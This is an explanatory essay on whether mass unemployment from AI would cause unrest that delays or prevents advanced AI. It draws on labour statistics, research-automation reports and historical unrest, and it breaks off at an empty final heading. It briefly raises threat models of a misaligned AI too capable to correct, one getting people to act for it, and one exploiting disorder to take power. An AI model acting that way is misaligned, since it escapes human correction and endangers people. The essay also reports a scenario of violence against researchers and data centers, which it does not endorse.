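# Would social unrest from mass unemployment delay or prevent advanced AI?

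## The argument that unrest would stop advanced AI

Some people who debate the risks of artificial intelligence expect it to cause mass unemployment. They think the resulting riots, violence and failing law enforcement will prevent, or at least delay, the development of the most powerful AI. Critics reply that governments would protect AI work during unrest and might even expand it, and that a capable AI system could use the disorder to gain power.

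In this dispute, advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, including systems far beyond human ability. Many writers call the lower end of this range artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the upper end superintelligence. Only a few companies and state programmes (the developers) can train the most capable models.

The question matters most to people who think advanced AI could be a catastrophe. Their main fear is a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend and is too capable for people to correct. Some think little time remains. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning addressed to loved ones and put the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). For anyone who believes a figure like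 that, a delay of even three or four years would be very valuable, provided people used it to make the systems safer. But for unrest to cause that delay in time, joblessness, anger and disorder would all have to arrive and disrupt AI development within about four years.

Beliefs about unrest also affect what people do now. Anyone confident that riots will stop AI has less reason to work on safety or campaign for regulation. Peder Skjelbred, in a paper co-written for the journal *Philosophy of AI*, instead proposes using unrest over rapid automation to win a long-lasting ban on developing advanced AI.

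### Delay, prevention and degrees of disorder

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for delay and prevention. Delay means that advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would, while prevention means that nobody builds it for many generations, if ever. A mob that burned down a data center would destroy some of the chips a developer uses to train and run models, and might delay that developer by months. Prevention would require an obstacle that lasted for decades in every country able to build advanced AI, so evidence that riots can cause delay is only weak evidence that they can cause prevention.

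Unrest ranges from disruptive protest to riots, sabotage and armed violence. A breakdown of order, in which police, courts and government can no longer enforce the law over large areas, is much rarer, and a country can have years of unrest without coming near one.

Protest against AI already exists, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes it as a kind of rehearsal for Luddism, the machine-breaking movement of early nineteenth-century English textile workers. According to the paper, current protests are too small to halt the diffusion of AI, meaning its spread through the economy, though they may grow, particularly if they merge with grievances over surveillance, censorship or disinformation. Slowing diffusion is different from slowing development. If workers stop an insurer from replacing its clerks with AI, the developer that sold the insurer its software may still go on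 training the next model.

Opposition can also delay or prevent advanced AI without disorder. Backlash is organised political and social opposition to AI, through votes, laws, boycotts, strikes or stigma. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) relies on stigma alone, which requires neither job losses nor violence. It argues that if the public came to regard AI researchers as it regards white nationalists, anyone sensitive to social pressure would leave the field, and AGI would not arrive for a long time. Klee's *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, an entry for an essay prize on AI forecasts, criticises such forecasts more broadly for leaving society out.

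### A scenario of revolt

The fullest early version of the argument that unrest would stop advanced AI is a forum essay from February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. Its author had looked forward to AGI for most of a decade and thought it had a 95% chance of arriving by 2030, but had recently begun to dread what would happen before it arrived.

In the scenario, inventions as disruptive as the car, television and the smartphone arrive in rapid succession, and each eliminates jobs. People coped with earlier inventions partly because they still had to go to work the next morning. This time, at least half of the working population has no job. The US government introduces an emergency income of $1,000 or $2,000 a month, or perhaps $3,000 in the most generous places.

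The money prevents unrest for some weeks. Then people compare it with what they used to earn, and for most of them it is a steep pay cut. It also doesn't restore a career or a plan for life. The jobless now have time to listen to the leaders of the AI industry, some of whom warn that the machines may kill everyone, while others look forward to people's grandchildren being digital minds. Crowds smash server farms, drag out researchers and kill them, and bomb the emerging superintelligence. Technological progress stops almost overnight, possibly for good, and society collapses.

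The author admitted to dramatising, but expected real events to run along similar lines. The argument depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that people would be as angry about lost expectations as about lost income, so cash would not placate them. The second is that joblessness would rise quickly. The author thought a society could adapt if joblessness took 30 to 40 years to settle at half the workforce, but not if it took five. The third is that robots would remain unfit for mass crowd control for about another decade, so AGI would arrive while industry still depended on human workers and people still defended the data centers. If capable robots came sooner, the revolt would face robots instead of people.

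The author thought unemployment below 50% could be enough. In replies to readers, many of whom objected to the scenario, the author expected severe pressure on companies and governments by the time unemployment reached 30%, and claimed that rates as low as 15% had set off severe unrest in the past. The Great Depression is an obvious counterexample, since unemployment in the United States reached about a quarter of the workforce without a revolution. The author replied that few people in the 1930s expected such rates to last, whereas workers facing automation would see 30% as the floor. This is a good reason to include expectations in the definition of mass unemployment: joblessness of roughly 15% of the workforce or more that people expect to last.

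The argument has little evidence that mass unemployment would lead to violence. It relies mostly on a sweeping claim that people have always violently resisted threats to their prosperity, and on a comparison with the protests that followed the Covid lockdowns of 2020. Neither shows how often large job losses have led to violence, or how severe that violence was.

The essay has several other endings. In one, a ruling elite exterminates the rebels, though the author thought this unlikely because there would be too little time to organise it and too few machines to carry it out. In another, the revolt destroys industrial civilisation, the rebels turn on each other, and humanity stays at a lower technological level indefinitely. In a third, Russia or China sees that it cannot catch up with Western AI, attacks while its rivals are in chaos, and presents itself as humanity's saviour from reckless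 technology companies. In the one happy ending, a well-intentioned superintelligence takes charge of the economy, slows change and gives work back to everyone who wants it.

The author treated the destruction as possibly useful only once, writing that a setback of a few decades would be ideal because researchers could use the time to make AI safe. But the author considered such a limited setback a remote possibility. The rest of the essay is a warning, and it proposes keeping jobs that nobody needs. Employers and governments would preserve or even invent such jobs, and set an end date too distant to frighten the people who hold them. Meanwhile, AI research would slow down and the culture would get used to life without careers, with today's children as the last generation to go to school to get a job. The author did not expect any major economy to try this, because automation would be cheaper.

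### A lower danger point

A shorter forum comment reaches a similar conclusion from smaller numbers. Replying to an essay about whether a society run by superintelligence would be desirable, the commenter argued that the world might never reach that point, because AI development could first enrage ordinary people and so defeat itself.

In this argument, AI takes over digital work quickly while robots lag by at least a few years, partly because people demand much higher reliability from a machine than from a person when mistakes could cause physical harm. People who can work remotely are therefore among the first to lose their jobs. Noticeable benefits also come later, since most people would notice a machine that cooked their dinner far more than a laboratory breakthrough. For a few years, the public sees people losing their salaries to AI and getting little in return, and looks for something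 to blame. Those who lose their jobs also spend less, which leads to a recession. Companies fail, and business owners turn against AI too.

The comment's author expects little to happen if 0.1% of people lose their jobs to AI. At 5 to 10%, the newly jobless could organise huge protests, sabotage data centers and attack the people who promoted AI. A few years of unemployment at 15 to 20% would be enough to start what the author calls a "Jihad", a reference to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, an essay in favour of banning AI research, recounts the novels' Butlerian Jihad, a hundred-year war in which humanity overthrows the machines that enslaved it. Afterwards, humanity forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

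The lower figure would not be enough by itself to cause widespread sabotage, because rich countries have gone through unemployment of 5 to 10% many times without it. The difference would have to be that the jobless share a single culprit and see no way back into work. The comment also mixes two routes to stopping AI, disorder and political backlash. Sabotage is disorder, but the author also draws a parallel with immigration, an issue that helped decide a US presidential election, and suggests that a candidate could win by promising to stop AI. That would be backlash, which could succeed even in an orderly country.

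### How widely people share the worry

In July 2026 economists and technology leaders jointly warned that AI could cause large-scale job losses (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (2026), more than 200 people signed the warning, including 16 winners of the Nobel prize in economics and representatives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They thought AI's effects over the coming decade could be larger than those of the industrial revolution, and that markets left to themselves could leave many ordinary workers behind. They wanted incentives for systems that assist workers instead of replacing them, rules for how companies use AI, and better retraining and social insurance, but they did not ask for limits on AI as such.

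Some writers also worry that mass unemployment from AI could threaten political stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that existing safety nets suit temporary unemployment or trouble in one sector, and would cope badly with job losses across many industries at once. It proposes managing the disruption, for instance with a tax on AI services that funds rebates, and argues that staying competitive in AI requires, among other things, an honest view of the labour market. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) warns that AGI could set off a breakdown of the state by displacing large numbers of the educated elite in a country already under political stress. It contrasts this with earlier waves of automation, which mostly hurt workers with less skill and education. The news site Futurism has made a popular version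 of the argument, suggesting that people who lose the wage they need to survive may feel they have nothing left to lose, though it also called mass unemployment from AI a major "if".

Far fewer people argue that job losses would lead to revolt. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers have said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Among the pessimists about work, five argued that disruption would happen faster than schools, retraining and other institutions could adapt, and two that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. One speaker argued that the result would be revolution, because people whose labour is worth too little lose their stake in the system. That chain of reasoning ends in revolution, authoritarian control and socialism, but a government of that kind might want advanced AI as much as its predecessor did.

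### The premises

Taken apart, the argument from disorder needs four things to be true.

1. AI causes mass unemployment before advanced AI exists.
2. This unemployment leads to violence and a loss of order.
3. The disorder takes resources away from AI development, either by destroying them or by crowding out, which means that money, staff, attention or protection go to something more urgent.
4. It does so wherever someone could build advanced AI, and for long enough to matter.

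Each premise depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. A person who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 41%. At 50% each, the result would be about 6%. The argument is harder to make for prevention than for delay, mainly because "long enough" in the fourth premise then means generations rather than a few years. Backlash doesn't require the second premise if people who have lost their jobs, or fear they will, vote for a ban.

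People who make this argument often add a fifth claim to these four, that the delay would make people safer. Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the fifth. Whether a delay helps depends on what developers, governments and safety researchers can do during it, and they may get less done amid social disorder.

Opponents dispute each step of this argument. Advanced AI could arrive while most people still have jobs, because much work requires physical labor or a person's presence, and because research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI, could speed up its development. Governments could contain public anger with income support, larger police forces and AI surveillance. They could also decide that AI was essential to recovery or national security, and give it more funding and protection. If one country fell into chaos, developers in a more stable one could continue.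 Disorder could also make AI less safe by weakening oversight of developers or giving a misaligned system an opportunity to take power.

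## Whether mass unemployment would come before advanced AI

For unrest to stop advanced AI, large numbers of people would have to lose their jobs before a developer finished building it. Advanced AI could easily come first. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but mass unemployment would require employers throughout the economy to replace workers with AI, which usually takes much longer.

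### Building AI and adopting it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their view, divides the process into four steps. First, researchers invent something, such as a new way to train models. Then companies develop products from it. Next, people and firms choose whether to use them. Finally, in the step called diffusion, procedures, organisations, laws and norms change to support wide use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, because testing a model does not establish whether a product built on it is useful.

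A hospital that wanted AI to handle its billing, for example, would have to connect the software to patient records, decide who was liable for mistakes and satisfy privacy regulators. To replace its nurses, it would also need robots that could lift and wash patients safely. People can be slow to change their habits even when nothing stands in their way. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that on a given day only 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users had been using the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An O'Reilly article cites those figures as a measure of how far the use of AI lags behind what it can do.

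AI research faces fewer of these obstacles. A developer that automates its own research is its own customer, its staff work mostly on computers, and it can change its procedures without persuading anyone outside the company. It still needs compute for experiments, and it needs people to judge the results as long as AI can't. But three or four companies could automate much of their research while hospitals were still working out billing.

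*Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views of how far AI development could get ahead of its use. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a developer builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view is that inventors need feedback from real-world use to make progress. Neither view fits the argument that unrest would delay or prevent advanced AI. In the first, advanced AI could arrive while most people still had jobs. In the second, jobs would change first, but over decades, and even the 2023 essay about a revolt says society could adapt to a change that slow. The argument is strongest if companies replace workers within a few years while AI research still depends on people.

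Narayanan expects diffusion to stay slow even after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. But in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Many people worried about AI expect exactly such a discontinuity, so this qualification leaves much of the dispute open.

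### Whether investors would force automation to come first

Unrest might come too late, because AI systems could become dangerous long before businesses used them widely enough to provoke workers. Automation faces many barriers, and the development of highly capable models faces fewer. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred raise this objection in *Automation and Its Discontents* against their own plan to use anger over automation to win a ban. They reply that highly capable models require enormous investment, and that investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit, so companies have to launch products that earn enough to justify the next round of spending. If development proceeds this way, they think rapid automation would probably come before models that threaten humanity's survival.

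The finances of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, support part of this reply, because they show that customers are buying its products in quantity. In October 2026 the company published its accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public. They showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to accounting, because the company's value had risen and it had to revalue notes it had issued to investors. If so, the loss is not evidence that investors will pay for research without waiting for sales. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months.

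But those sales did not require mass unemployment, since Anthropic made them while US unemployment was close to 4%. Investors also pay for what they expect a company to achieve later, which in Anthropic's case includes automating research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. Investors who accept that plan are funding research automation, which could produce advanced AI before unrest could delay or prevent it.

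Future spending supports Sterri and Skjelbred's argument better. Anthropic had $131 billion, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it had committed to spend on compute, so it will need far more revenue. How many jobs AI would replace in earning that revenue depends largely on its price. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's belief that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value worldwide in 2025. Suppose all developers together needed $1 trillion a year. If they earned it by selling AI that cost as much as the labour it replaced, AI would replace 2.5% of that work. If AI cost a tenth as much, it would replace 25%, which could cause mass unemployment if the workers found nothing else to do. AI might also earn revenue by helping people do more, without replacing anyone, which is how Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity.

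Scherer doubts that generative AI can replace large numbers of knowledge workers. If it can't, developers could run short of money before they cause mass unemployment or build advanced AI. The delay would then come from disappointed investors rather than social unrest, though a state programme could carry on without paying customers.

### Physical work and a fast takeover

Readers of the 2023 essay made the "too late" objection more concretely. One asked how an AI that could not yet act in the physical world would take jobs from people who work with their hands or face to face. The reader argued that most jobs need physical activity or personal contact, and that only a particular class of people thinks and communicates for a living. The reader also thought AI might be able to act in the world soon after it could improve itself, because an AI without robots could get people to do things for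 it. In the reader's scenario, AGI becomes superhuman while most people still have jobs and only a vague idea of what AI researchers expect.

The essay's author answered that professional work made up roughly 60% of the American economy, and that automating half of it within five years would be painful enough to force the government to act. The author also expected robots to do some physical work by the late 2020s, so estimated that unemployment would peak at around 50%, or possibly 70% if companies rushed to automate early. On the length of the gap, the author guessed that AGI would need no more than 10% of the labour force to realise its full potential, but admitted that the number was arbitrary.

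That last guess supports the reader's argument more than the author's. An AI that needed only a tenth of the workforce could hire those people, and would have less reason to wait for robots. The estimate for professional work is more useful, but it gives 30% unemployment only if everyone whose work AI took over stayed jobless. The author also had no evidence that companies would move so quickly, and nearly four of the five years have passed.

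### What has happened to jobs so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The bureau counted 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job. Adding them to the 6.9 million unemployed would raise the rate to about 7%, less than half the 15% that counts as mass unemployment here. About 19 million more people would have to become unemployed for the official rate to reach 15%.

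Companies are not laying off unusual numbers of people either. In September 2026 they laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of everyone on their payrolls, and hired 5.4 million. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record in early November.

If AI is costing people jobs, it is mainly by making companies hire less. The best evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It compares workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a drop in sales. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the less exposed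 ones by September 2025. The August 2026 revision, with data through June 2026, puts the gap at 19%. This means the more exposed occupations employed about 81 workers in this age group for every 100 they would have employed if they had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the authors found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. It remained when the authors excluded technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of it began before generative AI. The pattern was also stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The authors treat their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused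 the decline.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey and did not find it. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with bachelor's degrees from June to August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. They compared the change in this group's unemployment with the changes for older graduates and for young people without degrees, since a general slowdown would affect all three groups. They found no statistically significant extra rise among the recent graduates. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one as unemployed, although this raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points.

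Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the shortfall in programming employment without becoming unemployed. That person may well be angry, but is not one of the unemployed people whose unrest the argument depends on.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. The two groups cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI had caused all of it, the gap would be less than 1% of the labour force. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain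 Unclear* (2026).

Companies' explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence, because blaming AI can sound better to shareholders than admitting to poor sales. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20% of the total, but for only 1,265 in October. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such cuts since May 2023, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). US employers lay off several times that many people in an ordinary month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 new data center construction jobs, although few of the graphic designers and customer service workers who lost their jobs will have moved into construction.

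### Forecasts of job losses

Goldman's economists think most of the job losses from AI are still to come. In their outlook for 2027, published in November 2026, they noted that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that the layoff rate had stayed historically low. They expected one more year of a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" before AI displaced more workers. They did not forecast a recession in 2027.

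A recession matters because companies tend to automate when business is bad. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimated in October 2026 that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had upended. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years.

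Displacing 9% of workers would raise unemployment by less than 9 percentage points, because people find new jobs. If AI displaced them evenly over ten years and each took a year to find work, unemployment would be about 0.9 points higher at any one time. If companies displaced all of them during a two-year recession, it would be about 4.5 points higher. US unemployment peaked at about 10% in the recession that began in 2008. A recession that severe, combined with all the displacement Briggs expects, could bring the rate close to 15%. This is an extreme case, but it shows roughly how quickly the labour market would have to change for mass unemployment to arrive within a few years.

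In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that there will not be joblessness on the scale of 2009 to 2013 that lasts even longer than it did then. Berger expects disruption to come in irregular bursts, occupation by occupation, over "years and probably decades". By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so the prediction has not failed, but US unemployment has fallen since he made it. Amodei has also begun to stress that when AI automates 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%.

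### Research automation

Inside AI companies, change has been much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate was not independent because it relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of progress. If AI finished that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining human tasks and the wait for experiments to finish would limit the speed. But the 26% leaves out work that people lead, which AI can also speed up.

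METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, tried to measure speed more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using internal company data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Well-specified tasks are also easier for AI than deciding what to investigate.

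Google DeepMind, another leading developer, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither suggests that AI can yet run a research programme on its own.

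On this evidence, research automation is closer than mass unemployment. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from almost none to a quarter within six months. Over the past year, the US unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point. A deep recession could still bring mass unemployment first, particularly if the work humans still do in AI research proves hard to automate.

### Two invented timelines

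The table gives two possible sequences. The years and percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Year | Layoffs first | Research first |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A recession begins and companies replace office workers. Unemployment reaches 10%. | AI does nearly all AI research. Unemployment is 5%. |
| 2029 | Unemployment reaches 15%. People still lead most AI research. | A developer has advanced AI. Unemployment is 6%. |
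| 2031 | Unemployment is 18%. | Unemployment reaches 15%. |
| 2034 | AI does nearly all AI research. | Advanced AI is in wide use. |
| 2035 | A developer has advanced AI. | |

If layoffs come first, unrest has about six years to affect development. Developers still need researchers willing to come to work, builders for new data centers, and investors who believe the products will sell. If sabotage and strikes stopped construction for two years and no developer could build elsewhere, advanced AI might arrive in 2037 instead of 2035. If half the lost work could move to another country, the delay might be closer to one year.

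If research comes first, unemployment reaches 15% two years after advanced AI exists. Crowds could still damage data centers, which would reduce how many copies of the AI can run at once. They could also slow the construction of robot factories or get governments to forbid companies from replacing more workers, and they might stop other developers from catching up. But they would be too late to prevent the first system, and destroying one data center would not remove a model that its developer had copied to other data centers.

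Anger might start earlier, because people can react to job losses they expect. Sterri and Skjelbred count well-founded expectations of automation as a possible trigger, alongside automation itself. In the research-first timeline, people would have to act on such expectations by 2028, when 95% of the workforce still has jobs.

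## Whether mass unemployment leads to violence and loss of order

Unemployment could pass 15% while people still lead AI research. The jobless would then have to cause enough disorder to disrupt that research. Peaceful protest can change policy, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from training a model. Rioters and saboteurs can destroy equipment or frighten staff away, so repeated attacks might delay a developer. Stopping every developer in a country for years would take a breakdown of order or an insurgency (an organised armed campaign against the government).

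Some European states have survived a great deal of unrest. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted coups in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had about 1.5 incidents a year. Italy had the most in any year, with 38 in 1947, including 19 riots and seven general strikes, and the Italian republic survived. Germany had five attempts to overthrow the government in 1923 alone, yet its democracy lasted another decade. These counts are crude, since a gathering of a hundred people and a march of a million each count as one demonstration.

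### Resignation in an Austrian town

Socialists between the wars argued about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Marcus writes in *Austria* that Otto Bauer, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, suggested settling the question by studying Marienthal, a small town south of Vienna. Its only factory had recently closed, putting 1,200 people out of work. Starting in late 1931, ten psychologists spent a combined total of about 120 working days there. They visited a hundred families, recorded what people ate and how they spent their time, and collected figures from the town's clubs and library.

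*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933) describes a town that had lost interest in politics. It had been a stronghold of the labour movement, where party meetings sometimes ended in fist fights. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democrats lost a third of their local members and the German nationalist athletic club lost half, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60%, while subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27%, even though it cost more than twice as much. During the heated provincial election of 1932, the worst that happened in Marienthal was that someone destroyed a few posters. The Social Democrats' share of the vote went from 80% to 79%.

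The most common attitude was resignation. Resigned families kept their homes in order and looked after their children, but they made no plans and expected nothing to change. A smaller group stayed active and hopeful, while others fell into despair or stopped looking after themselves. The poorest families were the most demoralised, so poorer families were less active in every way, including politically. Some people anonymously accused their neighbours of working while drawing unemployment relief. These reports rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later ones were false.

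The finding surprised many Marxists, who had expected misery to produce a revolution. The study came out of Austrian Marxism (Clavey 2021, *Resiliency or Resignation*), so it is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking by people who feared revolt. But Marienthal was one small town where almost everyone had lost their livelihood at the same time. Jahoda and colleagues noted that German politics was far more violent in 1932, and suggested that Marienthal was calm because its people shared the same fate. Resignation also did not protect Austrian democracy, since an authoritarian government was in power by late 1933.

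### Joblessness and insurgency

Unemployment could be more dangerous if armed groups recruited the jobless. A person without work gives up less by joining an insurgency, and much aid spending in conflict zones relies on that reasoning. Berman, Callen and colleagues tested this reasoning in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines in *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2010). They matched unemployment surveys with military records of attacks on government and allied forces, including 148,546 incidents in Iraq. They compared each district or province with itself over time, so that lasting local differences such as religion would not distort the result.

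Attacks were less frequent when unemployment was higher. The pattern was clearest in the Philippines and weaker in the other two countries, but the three results together make it very unlikely that attacks rose with unemployment. Unemployment had no significant link with attacks that killed civilians.

This doesn't show that losing a job made anyone peaceful. Checkpoints and blast walls prevent attacks but also keep people from reaching work or markets, so tighter security could explain both the calm and the joblessness. Poor people may also sell information about insurgents for less money. The researchers caution that insurgency may still attract unemployed men, and that other forces may be hiding the effect (Wilson Quarterly, 2012). Some earlier research they cite links economic hardship to more crime and unrest. In the United States, crime rises with unemployment. In rural Colombia, insurgent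 violence falls when farm prices rise, and in Brazil, economic shocks drive poor people to invade large estates.

Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines already had armed organisations that could take in recruits. In most rich countries, someone would have to build one first. Sabotage needs fewer people, and the main danger to a small group may be a neighbour who informs the police. If so, public sympathy for the saboteurs would matter more than the number of people out of work.

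### Breaking machines in England

The Luddites, the most famous opponents of labour-saving machines, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and textile workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire soon attacked other machinery. Many were skilled craftsmen who still had work and were defending their pay and standing. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent more than 10,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the textile industry kept mechanising.

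The Swing riots are better evidence that machines can cause violence. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five. From August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen rioted more than 3,000 times across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines.

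Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located machines through old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but had not been more prone to riots before the machines spread. By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the advertisements and surveys missed most of the machines.

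The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could look for work elsewhere. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, which left labourers with little income besides wages.

Soldiers eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In their 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The 2020 article doesn't repeat that result. If that result is right, riots can delay a technology locally even when soldiers put them down, though farmers elsewhere in England kept using machines.

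### The Great Depression

Americans protested much more than the people of Marienthal. By March 1933, about 15 million were out of work. Rosenzweig's *Organizing the Unemployed* describes hunger marches, sit-ins at relief offices, looting of food shops and crowds that blocked evictions. In Chicago, Communists led or joined 2,088 mass demonstrations in the first five years of the Depression. Communists claimed that 1.25 million people took part in a national day of protest on 6 March 1930, when New York police beat demonstrators in Union Square. Over the next five months, police arrested more than 4,000 people at radical demonstrations.

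Yet the organised movement of the unemployed had only about 100,000 active members in 1933, less than 1% of the jobless. People moved in and out of work, and the most capable organisers were often the first to find jobs. Many members joined to get help with a relief payment or an eviction, and slogans about imperialist war or the Chinese Soviets put them off.

By 1932 hunger marches and small riots were common across the United States, according to the Library of Congress. That June, nearly 20,000 veterans of the First World War marched on Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. A reporter for The Nation, in *The Bonus Army Scares Mr. Hoover*, rejected the idea that they were the start of a fascist movement, but saw a new restlessness among the unemployed. President Hoover feared a riot and, according to a Macmillan textbook, ordered in the army, which destroyed the veterans'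 camp with tanks and drove them out with bayonets and tear gas. The government kept control of the capital, but the spectacle cost Hoover public support, and voters removed him in November.

Mass unemployment helped bring down democracy in Germany, but it was not enough by itself. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while Nazis and Communists fought in the streets, and Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Macmillan's *Mass Unemployment* puts the 1932 unemployment rate at 25% in Germany and 32% in Australia, which remained a democracy. Germany had also lost a war, lived through hyperinflation and faced repeated coup attempts, and its government was cutting spending during the slump.

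Even in Germany, order did not break down. The Nazis took over a working state and made it more powerful. That was a political disaster, but a dictatorship with a functioning police force could still protect and fund a research programme.

### Whether 15% is enough

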